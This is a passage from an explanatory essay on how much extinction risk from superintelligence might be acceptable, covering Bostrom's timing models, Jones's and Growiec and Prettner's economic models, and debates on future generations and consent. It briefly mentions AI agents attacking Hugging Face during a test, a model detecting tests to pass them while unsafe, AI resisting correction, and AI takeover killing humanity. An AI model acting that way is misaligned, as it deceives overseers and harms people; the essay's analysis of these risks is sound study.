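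The numbers in these scenarios are assumptions, since nobody has seen such a windfall. The plan also depends on somebody pausing. A company with a four-month lead could use the first stage but would lose its lead during the second. If it hurried to AGI and then skipped the pause, people would face the higher risk without the safety work meant to justify it.

The model also assumes that the system does no harm before launch, apart from any effect on ordinary mortality. This is a serious weakness, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Gan's model includes danger during development, which is one reason an early pause does better in that model.

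### Launching when the tests look good

Nobody will know the true risk of catastrophe on the day AGI is ready, so another version of the model starts with seven equally likely values for it, from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test.

Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but not a moderately dangerous one. A system with a 10% risk of failing each test would pass three in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 51% of the time, so three passes barely help distinguish between them. A system with an 80% risk would pass all three less than 1% of the time.

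With tests, the best plan is a rule for when to launch instead of a fixed date. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk.

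The gains from testing are small, from less than 0.1% to about 3.6% in Bostrom's measure of value, partly because the assumed tests are rare and crude. Researchers might also learn from real tests what to fix. But a model that detected a test could pass it without being safe. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

### How a medical breakthrough would change the timing

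If people stopped dying of old age before superintelligence arrived, they could wait much longer for it. Bostrom tests this by supposing that mortality falls to 1/1,400 a year as soon as AGI is ready, whether or not anyone deploys it. He also tests the opposite case, where near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous and mortality doubles. The table shows the best pause length when AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then.

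| Risk if launched today | Ordinary mortality | Mortality doubles | Mortality falls to 1/1,400 | The same fall, with a 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 7.4 years | 22.2 years |

The first three columns of delays use the 3% discount rate. At that rate, people still want superintelligence soon even if they hardly ever die, because they expect it to improve their lives. People who discount the future less are willing to wait decades when the risk is high.

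A smaller medical advance could also lengthen the best delay. In the basic timing formula, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, halving the 2.5% mortality rate Bostrom uses lengthens the best delay from eight months to 6.6 years. Halving the current death rate of 0.75% lengthens it from 11.4 years to 18.7.

Cures from specialised AI can therefore strengthen the case for delaying superintelligence, provided the AI doesn't bring superintelligence much closer. Someone who wants to slow down frontier AI has good reason to support more tools like AlphaFold, faster clinical trials and research into ageing.

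Cures that are expected soon could make a longer wait for superintelligence reasonable. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then expose them to about as much risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now, because they would face five years at the usual risk and 45 years at a tenth of it. Bostrom suggests that a launch in 50 years might make sense in that case.

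He doubts that such a breakthrough will come soon, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach billions of people. If mortality changes sharply around the time AGI arrives, he thinks it is more likely to rise than fall. A breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is several decades away.

One reader on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been debated, thought he had passed over the most important alternative, which is large medical gains without superintelligence. He models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of such gains, although he says they could change the timing considerably. The criticism is fair, because the main results assume that no such gains occur. In the discussion he thought, without giving a probability, that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity medicine, and he saw this as another reason for any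 pause to come late.

Others asked why he had left out cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it worked, someone who died during a delay might still benefit from superintelligence. He thought there was some chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but pointed out that almost nobody uses them.

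### Old and young, sick and healthy

The average remaining life is 40 years, but a patient with two years to live and a healthy student would choose very different launch dates. The table applies the basic timing formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. These figures are not in the paper.

| Average years left without superintelligence | Best to launch once the risk is down to | Best delay |
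|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | None |
| 10 | 48% | None |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years |

The formula probably understates how long young people should wait, because it spreads their deaths evenly over their lives. If healthy 20-year-olds had a mortality of 0.1% a year, only about 2% of them would die in the next 20 years, while the risk from a launch would fall from 20% to 2.4%. Waiting would therefore greatly improve their odds, but many 80-year-olds would die before the launch.

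Bostrom argues that this conflict should shift policy towards an earlier date. On a prioritarian view, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Old and sick people have less time to wait for better odds, and poor or unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain. Giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay.

On average, people in poor countries have fewer years left to live than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and the difference in age only partly offsets this gap.

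Old people have fewer years ahead of them but have already had more, so whether they count as worse off depends on how one compares lives. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, when there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because she has lived for less time. Both would have the same total lifespan without treatment, so their claims seem at least roughly equal.

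People also care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### The "full cup" objection

The "full cup" view, as Bostrom calls it, is that dying at 30 is a tragedy, but a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living much longer. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer. It removes most of the value of a 1,400-year life and gives more weight to young people, who could lose the years they would normally have had.

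Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before she turns 70, and superintelligence would make all 40 nearly certain. If years after 70 have no value, an immediate launch gives her at most four extra years and puts 36 at risk. She should refuse any risk of death from the launch above 10%, unless superintelligence would also make the years before 70 much better.

Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because they confuse old age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and loss of independence. If medicine restored youthful health, and friends and family lived on too, he sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

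The study is good evidence against the view that extra years stop having value at 70, since even very ill people valued their remaining time highly. It provides little evidence about whether the 900th year of a life would matter as much as the 50th. Some readers added that many people, including many religious people, don't want radically longer lives. The risk-averse version of the model allows the value of extra years to decline gradually, which seems more plausible than a sudden stop at 70.

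### The wider objections

One critic on LessWrong noticed a footnote where Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. The critic argued that the first is even worse, because in the second the surviving 3% could have children and carry on what people value.

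Bostrom replied that killing people at random might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers were the same. Some egalitarians would also object that the second deal leaves people with extremely unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they don't remove the difficulty, which also affects the more moderate models. By this comparison, launching at an 18.6% risk is equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people to benefit the rest.

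Several readers thought he had left out the worst possibilities. In his models, a failed launch kills everyone, but a superintelligence might instead keep people in misery or give a small group permanent power over everyone else. Including these outcomes could greatly lower the tolerable risk. For example, if failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the launch-or-never limit would fall from 97% to just under 49%.

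Another objection was that the advice might never lead to a launch. If the best delay is three years now, it might still be three years a year from now, when there will be a new population with about 40 years left on average. But the risk will have fallen during that year, so the remaining delay will be about two years. The recommended launch date would keep moving back only if safety research stalled or the people in charge kept changing their minds.

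Critics most often objected to the person-affecting view itself. They said that people alive today care about their children's lives and about whether humanity survives, so counting only their own years of life leaves out much of what they want. One critic called the view "sociopathic". Others defended it as a serious position in ethics and said that most people care mainly about those already alive. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a complete guide, but thinks it could be one part of a better theory. He argued that it is useful to find out what each part implies before combining them. Haggstrom separately objected on grounds of consent, which raises the question of who may take the gamble. These models do not cover that question.

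His paper also states that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly managed pause could do harm. One critic expected people to quote the slogan and the surgery comparison without that warning.

Another reader tested how much the results depend on pure self-interest by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the basic model, where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they could then wait almost 11 years to launch instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from about 1,121 years to 1,009, and the risk at launch would be 6.4% instead of 18.6%.

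## How much extinction risk economic models accept for longer lives

Superintelligence could make people much richer as well as healthier. Bostrom's life-expectancy models include this only roughly, by counting later years as twice as good. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction faster economic growth could justify, and how the answer changes if AI also lengthens lives. He imagines a social planner, a single decision-maker who adds up everyone's welfare and picks the option with the highest expected total.

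### How quickly money loses its value

The planner's choice depends on how much better extra consumption makes people's lives. Jones uses a standard formula from economics:

*u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)*

- *u* is how good a year of life is, where being dead counts as zero.
- *c* is a person's yearly consumption, where 1 means today's US average.
- *γ*, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.
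- *ū* is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead.

When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, which economists call logarithmic utility. Doubling consumption then halves the value of an extra dollar. It cuts that value to a quarter if *γ* is 2 and to an eighth if *γ* is 3.

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life grows without limit as people get richer, but if *γ* is above 1, it can never exceed *ū*. Jones sets *ū* using American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. With *γ* at 2, a year of life today has a value of 6 and *ū* is 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better.

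In his simplest model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. The planner chooses how long to run it. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, and the planner stops once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (10% growth divided by 1% risk).

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Extinction risk the planner accepts |
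|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The 2% figure for acceptable extinction risk applies only when *γ* is 3, although short accounts of Jones's paper tend to give 33% for logarithmic utility and 2% or less for anyone more risk-averse. The results are also sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility, because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

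### What longer lives add

Jones then builds a richer model in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds permanently. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. If the AI succeeds, consumption grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. Success may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk the planner would accept.

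| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The effect of medicine is easiest to follow when *γ* is 2. The total value of the future is then

*value = 7/r − 1/(r + g)*

where *g* is the growth rate and *r* is the rate at which future welfare loses weight. Jones sets *r* at 1% plus the death rate, so it is 2% without AI. The value of a world without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. Growth of 10% raises this to 342, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 1 − 325/342, which is 4.9%. If the death rate also halves, *r* falls to 1.5% and the value rises to 458. The planner then accepts a risk of up to 29%.

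Nearly all of that increase comes from medicine. By the same formula, halving the death rate without extra growth would justify a 26% risk. Cutting the death rate by a tenth would justify about 5%, slightly more than permanently raising growth from 2% to 10% a year would.

More money makes each year a little better, up to a ceiling, but a longer life adds whole years, each nearly as valuable as the last. Jones says that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both are about whether people are alive.

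Halving the death rate is a very large gain, though. The 95% cut in cancer deaths that Amodei hopes for would prevent only about 15% of all deaths, which would lower the acceptable risk from 29% to about 12%. A ten-year delay between a successful launch and the halving of the death rate would lower it only to about 26%.

Jones also considers a planner who gives the future more weight. If AI only makes people richer, this planner is more cautious, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, since future generations would live longer too.

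That 91% is a poor guide to policy because it depends on an unusual choice of numbers. Jones lowers the 1% in *r* to −0.45%, so *r* is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. Halving the death rate therefore makes a constant level of welfare worth 11 times as much. With 0% instead of −0.45%, the acceptable risk would be about 52%. Jones gets 50% in a simpler example where the same number of people are born each year.

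### What a critic has to reject

A reader who accepts Jones's utility function and medical forecast but still finds a risk of more than one in four absurd has to reject one of two assumptions.

Jones assumes that death from disease and death from AI are equally bad. Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to 10% of the population dying, since each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that treating extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risk. If extinction is twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the acceptable risk falls from 29% to 14.5%, and if it is ten times as bad, to 2.9%.

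Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a reason to treat extinction risk differently from an individual's risk of death. When one person dies, other people can make up for the loss by having children, but after extinction nobody is left to do so. They cite an argument from evolutionary theory that natural selection should make living things more averse to risks that strike everyone together than to equal risks that strike individuals separately.

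The other assumption is that medicine never improves without the risky AI, so the death rate stays at 1% forever if the planner turns the AI down. Yet specialised AI, faster clinical trials or ordinary research might eventually achieve the same gain. I calculated the figures in the table using Jones's formula with *γ* at 2, assuming that the death rate would halve anyway after some delay. They are not in his paper.

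| When the death rate would halve without the risky AI | Extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| Never (Jones's assumption) | 29% |
| After 50 years | 20% |
| After 20 years | 12% |
| After 10 years | 9% |
| Immediately | 4% |

Someone who expects ordinary medicine to catch up within 20 years should therefore accept less than half the risk that Jones calculates, even if extinction is no worse than the deaths it causes. There is more reason to keep the 29% if Barnett is right that only general-purpose agents could bring such large gains.

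### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion than Jones. They study transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and they expect it to take over the most important decisions because human decision-makers would slow the economy down. Catastrophe can then happen in two ways. The AI may be misaligned from the start, or it may start out aligned but resist correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong. The probability of catastrophe is

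*p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · [p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄]*

where *p₁* is the chance that such AI arrives, *p₂* that it takes over, *p₃* that it is misaligned from the start, and *p₄* that an initially aligned AI cannot be corrected. Someone who put each of these at 50% would get a total of about 19%.

The paper's main case assumes that AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and risk aversion is 1.5. Under these assumptions, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. One passage gives 0.0028%, but the paper's detailed results support 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 45%.

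The same cautious planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3% discount rate, what happens 196 years from now carries about 0.28% of the weight it would have today, so the planner treats certain extinction then as roughly equivalent to a 0.28% chance of extinction now. Few people who worry about extinction would consider the two equivalent.

The 0.28% is much lower than Jones's figures mostly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life today, rather than the level of risk aversion. They assume that life is worth nothing at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model, and people are already so close to the maximum possible well-being that extra wealth can hardly help them.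 If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, their formula would put the limit on acceptable extinction risk at about 16%.

Their main results leave out medicine, so they do not refute Jones's finding about longer lives. They acknowledge that lower mortality would make the gamble more attractive, but they compare lower mortality to a fall in the background risk of human extinction, for example from asteroids or nuclear war, and say this risk is tiny compared with the danger from AI. That is a weak reply to Jones, because ordinary disease and old age kill far more people than those threats are expected to. Halving a 1% yearly death rate is a large benefit even if the background risk of extinction is close to zero.

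### Making the planner wait

Jones's planner must either take the AI as it is or never have it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden's 2024 post for effective altruists, extends the simple model to include pauses that make AI safer and economic growth without AI.

The planner is more cautious when the economy can grow without AI, because living standards then keep rising after the AI is turned off. In one case with nearly logarithmic utility, 2% growth without AI shortens the time the planner runs the AI from 37 years to 15.

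Houlden then supposes that a six-month pause lowers the yearly extinction risk of running the AI from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, while AI offers 30% growth. The pause improves expected welfare only if the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer, and either future welfare counts heavily or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, the loss of half a year of rapid growth outweighs the benefit of the added safety.

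Houlden also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original results, a pause was worthwhile in only a few cases, and the longest was 13 years. He added a correction in August 2025 because his code had sometimes returned a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in more cases. He left the original table in the post, but it is not reliable evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile.

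In Houlden's model, a pause delays only economic growth, because he leaves out the lives that AI might save. Adding the option to wait to the version of Jones's model that includes medicine shows how much this omission matters. Suppose launching AI today carries a 20% extinction risk, *γ* is 2, and a successful AI would halve the death rate. The planner prefers launching now to never launching, since the risk is below the 29% maximum the planner would accept. But the planner would rather wait ten years if that brought the risk below about 17%.

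In this example, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.26 percentage points. The earlier break-even figure for people now alive was 0.6 points, partly because it assumed that superintelligence would prevent 80% of deaths instead of half. Jones's 29% figure is therefore not an argument against a delay that makes AI safer. He says that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling, and that his calculations apply after that.

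### Paying to lower the risk

Besides waiting, people could make AI safer by spending money to reduce its risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much they should spend. If the spending works, patients could get the same cures at the same time with less risk.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than average yearly income. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

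In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. People who care only about themselves should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

That spending would come to roughly $4.5 trillion a year for the United States, to remove a third of a percentage point of risk. It is worthwhile in the model only because the lives are valued so highly. Jones therefore runs ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and how well spending works. On average, the best amount to spend is 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations but zero in a third, mostly because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. The best amount also falls to zero if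 spending is five times less effective than in the main case.

Growiec and Prettner get even larger figures. With logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to avoid an immediate 10% chance of extinction. That is the value of removing the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do. Jones's figures are more useful for setting a budget because he accounts for how well spending reduces the risk, although he has no measurements of this either. Money can pay for more researchers and computing power, but it may not shorten the years of testing that some safety work needs.

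### Whose risk aversion counts

In all of these calculations, an imaginary planner makes the decision. The LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* also assumes that society can decide about AI collectively, but calls this "a big if".

People with different levels of consumption would disagree about the gamble even if they agreed on all the probabilities. In Jones's simple model with *γ* at 2, a person with average US consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7% from an AI that offers 10% growth. Someone with half that consumption would accept up to 4%, because extra money would do more for them. Someone with twice the average would accept only about 0.8%.

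By this reasoning, the wealthy heads of AI companies should be more cautious than almost anyone else. But Growiec and Prettner think that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision, and that these people's public conduct suggests they are unusually willing to accept existential risk. Even a cautious leader might feel forced to take the gamble before a rival does.

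## Future generations and consent to the risk

Most of the calculations so far count only people alive today, or give little weight to anyone born much later. Giving future people full weight changes the break-even risk more than any other assumption. Separately, a gamble with a good expected outcome may still be wrong if the people at risk never consented to it.

### "Astronomical Waste"

The best-known case for counting future people is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many people could live if humanity spread beyond Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. If minds could also run on computers, Bostrom estimates that it could support about 10³⁸ lives a century. Even on the lower figure, each second of delay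 in settling the supercluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom still argues for putting safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use the supercluster for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a billion. The earlier figure of 5 chances in 10¹⁶ was even lower because it ignored the future lives that a delay would prevent.

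The argument holds even if people never settle space. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a later and more conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. In the invented cancer case, the drug and the earlier superintelligence together save about three million people if all goes well. These lives outweigh an added catastrophe probability of up to 1 in 2,800 if only people now alive count, but at most 1 in 3.4 billion if the 10¹⁶ future people are included. Without direct medical benefits, the break-even added risk falls from 0.6 percentage points per year of acceleration to 0.0000005, and the drug no longer affects the decision in practice.

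Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers people who care only about those already alive. If nobody already alive will live long enough to benefit from the settlement of galaxies, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He calls this a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. If some of them might live that long, they have reason to want speed as well as safety, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. His 2026 models quantify that choice, so they extend the 2003 paper more than they contradict it.

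Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay. Later writers often use it to mean the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*.

### A very strict limit for AI

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that AI's benefits would justify the risk of extinction only if that risk were negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. They respond to enthusiasts who say that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay by pointing out that it could lose the whole cosmos if it goes extinct. They also reject the comparison with a new drug's side effects, because the danger from AI is global.

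Reaching such a low risk could take a very long time. If the risk of launching superintelligence started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, it would take about 94 years to reach 0.001%, and nearly everyone alive today would die first. The risk would already be below 1% after 30 years, so the other 64 years would remove less than one percentage point. Someone who gives future people full weight can accept waiting those 64 years for that reduction, but someone who counts only people alive today should reject it.

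### Can anyone predict the far future?

Barnett thinks people can predict only short-term effects with any reliability. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, even with plenty of data, so he finds claims about billions of years not credible. Almost nobody would support a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would pay off over the next billion years, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently.

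Guthmann replied that how much we can predict depends on the question. Someone who knew only what a rainforest looked like could not name the animals in it, but could safely guess that they eat and drink. Someone who learned five million years ago that humans were coming might have foreseen trouble for chimpanzees, but little else. The effects of extinction are unusually easy to predict because the main one is permanent, whereas the effects of a housing policy soon mix with those of everything else.

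Barnett's objection works better against the assumption that the future would be good. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, and calls this a weak assumption because people usually think that lives today are worth living. But Guthmann points out that people disagree about whether humanity spreading through space would do more good than harm.

Unpredictability is also a problem for Barnett's case. Vasco Grilo, a commenter who broadly agrees with him, suggests that forecasts fail after a certain amount of change, however many years that takes. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, people might be able to forecast only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. The cures Barnett hopes for would arrive during this rapid change. Guthmann points out that nobody can claim the harms are unknowable and then treat the benefits as guaranteed.

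### Would a civilisation of AIs be worth as much?

Barnett's most important objection is that an AI that killed everyone would still be running and could settle the galaxies itself, whereas a large enough asteroid would leave nobody to do so. He says this "catastrophe of replacement" would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the distant future would still be full of intelligent beings.

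AI may not outlast humanity, even if it causes human extinction. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, points out that people could use AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone before AI can maintain itself. The power stations would then fail, and the AI would stop running. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers anything that permanently and drastically limits the potential of intelligent life, which would include a thriving AI civilisation with nothing of value in it.

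The commenter Denkenberger argues that replacing humanity with an AI civilisation cancels the loss only if the two civilisations are almost exactly equal in value. Suppose the AI civilisation were worth 99% as much as a human one with 10¹⁶ future lives. The missing 1% would equal 10¹⁴ lives, about 12,000 times the present population. For the loss to shrink to the size of today's population, the AI civilisation would have to be worth more than 99.9999% as much.

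This calculation suggests that the difference is huge, but not which civilisation would be better. Grilo asks whether dinosaurs would have thought their own extinction bad, even though it may have helped mammals, and eventually humans, to emerge. Someone with no idea which civilisation would be better should expect no difference on average, which leaves only the effects on people alive today to weigh. A reply to Barnett therefore needs a reason to expect less value from a civilisation of AIs.

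The AIs that replace humans might not be conscious. Bostrom calls such a future "a Disneyland without children", full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them. Barnett thinks this worry is confused because it assumes, without justification, that biological brains have something computers cannot reproduce. But nobody has shown that computers can reproduce it either. If there is a 50% chance that the AIs would be conscious, and their lives would then be as good as human ones, human extinction still loses half the expected value of the future, so the break-even probability only doubles, from 5 to 10 chances in a billion per year.

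Conscious AIs could also have bad lives. Dylan Richardson praised Barnett's post but thinks AI minds may be far stranger than Barnett supposes. Their experiences might begin and end with each task, or consist of agony that stops only when a person approves of their work. Richardson doubts that such minds would build a civilisation.

AIs might not value what people value. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, greater intelligence would make AI safely moral only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. Some very intelligent people know right from wrong and don't care. Even a well-meaning AI that maximised well-being might replace people with AIs that need fewer resources to be happy. A strictly impartial calculation could count that as an improvement, and many people will distrust the calculation for that reason.

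The way the AI took over would also be evidence about its values. If it had killed eight billion people to get what it wanted, it would have shown little concern for other minds, which is a bad sign for any minds it went on to create. That is a fairly good reason to expect less from the AI's civilisation than from a human one, though we can't infer how much less.

### Would a delay change anything permanently?

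Barnett says that even if AI control would be worse, a delay matters to the far future only if its effects last. If humans will eventually lose control anyway, preventing a takeover now only postpones that loss, and even thousands of years are very brief by astronomical standards.

Denkenberger also thinks humans will probably lose control eventually, but he objects to Barnett treating this as certain. If loss of control is 99% likely, 1% of the future is still at stake. With 10¹⁶ future lives, that is 10¹⁴ lives, and the break-even is about 0.00005 percentage points a year. Denkenberger adds that the stakes would remain astronomical even if the probability were 99.9999999%. That is true only if humanity settles space, because a billionth of 10¹⁶ lives is ten million, far fewer than the number of people alive now.

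A delay could also have lasting effects by changing which AI takes over. If researchers used the time to solve alignment, humans might hand control to systems that shared their aims, and that outcome could be as permanent as a hostile takeover. Barnett doubts that a delay would achieve this. His doubt is about how productive safety research would be over the next few years, so testing it doesn't require a forecast of the next billion years.

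He also rejects the general principle that people should be more cautious when the stakes are higher. He knows of no clear historical case in which it proved right, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised much more slowly. But history is a poor test of this principle, because nobody would have survived to record a case in which too little caution ended humanity.

### Between ignoring future people and counting them all

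Häggström wants the AI race to stop, but he has come to see arguments about people a million years from now as an "impractical detour". He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, or 10 billion if 10¹⁶ future people are included. With Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population, even a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe is higher than that, so anyone who took these calculations literally could never cross a street.

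Many people care about future generations without accepting calculations like these. One moderate position is to give weight to the next few generations, whose lives people can imagine and whose parents or grandparents are already alive. Another is to discount future people by a fixed percentage a year. At 1%, someone born 70 years from now counts about half as much as someone born today.

The table shows the break-even formula's results for these positions, excluding direct medical benefits. The calculations use a figure of 25 billion people for the next three generations and otherwise keep the population at its present size, with about 114 million births a year.

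| How future people count | Break-even, in points per year |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.60 |
| All births, discounted at 3% a year | 0.41 |
| All births, discounted at 1% a year | 0.25 |
| Next three generations, at half weight | 0.24 |
| Next three generations, at full weight | 0.15 |
| 10¹⁶ people, each at a millionth of full weight | 0.27 |
| 10¹⁶ people, each at a ten-thousandth | 0.005 |
| 10¹⁶ people, at full weight | 0.0000005 |

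Barnett rejected a ten-year delay that would cut extinction risk by one percentage point, or 0.1 points per year of delay. Caring about the next three generations as much as about people alive today would moderately strengthen the case for the delay, but he could still reject it. The delay would become worthwhile if he gave each of 10¹⁶ possible future people just four millionths of the weight of a living person.

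Discounting future lives keeps the far future from outweighing the present because the discount compounds. At 1% a year, even 10²³ people alive at once would count for less than today's population if they lived more than about 3,000 years from now. Bostrom's future people would be spread across the Virgo Supercluster, which light takes over a hundred million years to cross, so most of them would live too late to count for much. He wrote in 2003 that his conclusion could hold under some discounting, but it does not hold at a constant 1%. The usual objection to discounting is that pain is no less bad for happening later. It makes more sense to discount for the chance that humanity will already have died out for other reasons, but that chance may be much lower than 1% a year.

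Someone unsure which moral view is right might give a 10% probability to the impersonal view, which counts all future people, and 90% to the person-affecting view. If they simply average the two, they get 10¹⁵ future lives and a break-even of 0.000005 points. The impersonal view determines this result only because its numbers are bigger, even though they think it is probably wrong.

A moral parliament would avoid this. Each view gets seats in proportion to how likely it seems to be right, and its delegates debate and bargain with the others. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could use one to represent people who disagree about ethics. In the example, the impersonal view would have ten of the hundred seats. Its delegates could not impose a 94-year wait on everyone else, but they might trade their votes on other matters for a longer pause or more spending on safety. The result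 would depend on the bargaining rules, and there is no agreement on what those should be.

### Who has agreed to the risk?

Häggström imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Writing in August 2025, Häggström compares this with Altman's upcoming decision on whether to release GPT-5. The taxi driver asked the passengers first, but Häggström doubts that Altman had asked more than a few of the eight billion people who would share the risk.

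GPT-5 caused no catastrophe, but Häggström is concerned with what developers know beforehand. He cites the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had studied whether it might ignite the atmosphere and thought this very unlikely. The test went ahead even though their report called further work "highly desirable".

The taxi comparison leaves out the medical benefit. If the taxi were taking a woman with a heart attack to hospital, arriving five minutes sooner might save her life. She might gladly accept the jump, but her healthy children in the back seat might not.

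The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI would save humanity from other dangers. Häggström says only that his is well below the present risk, which he thinks is above 10%. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

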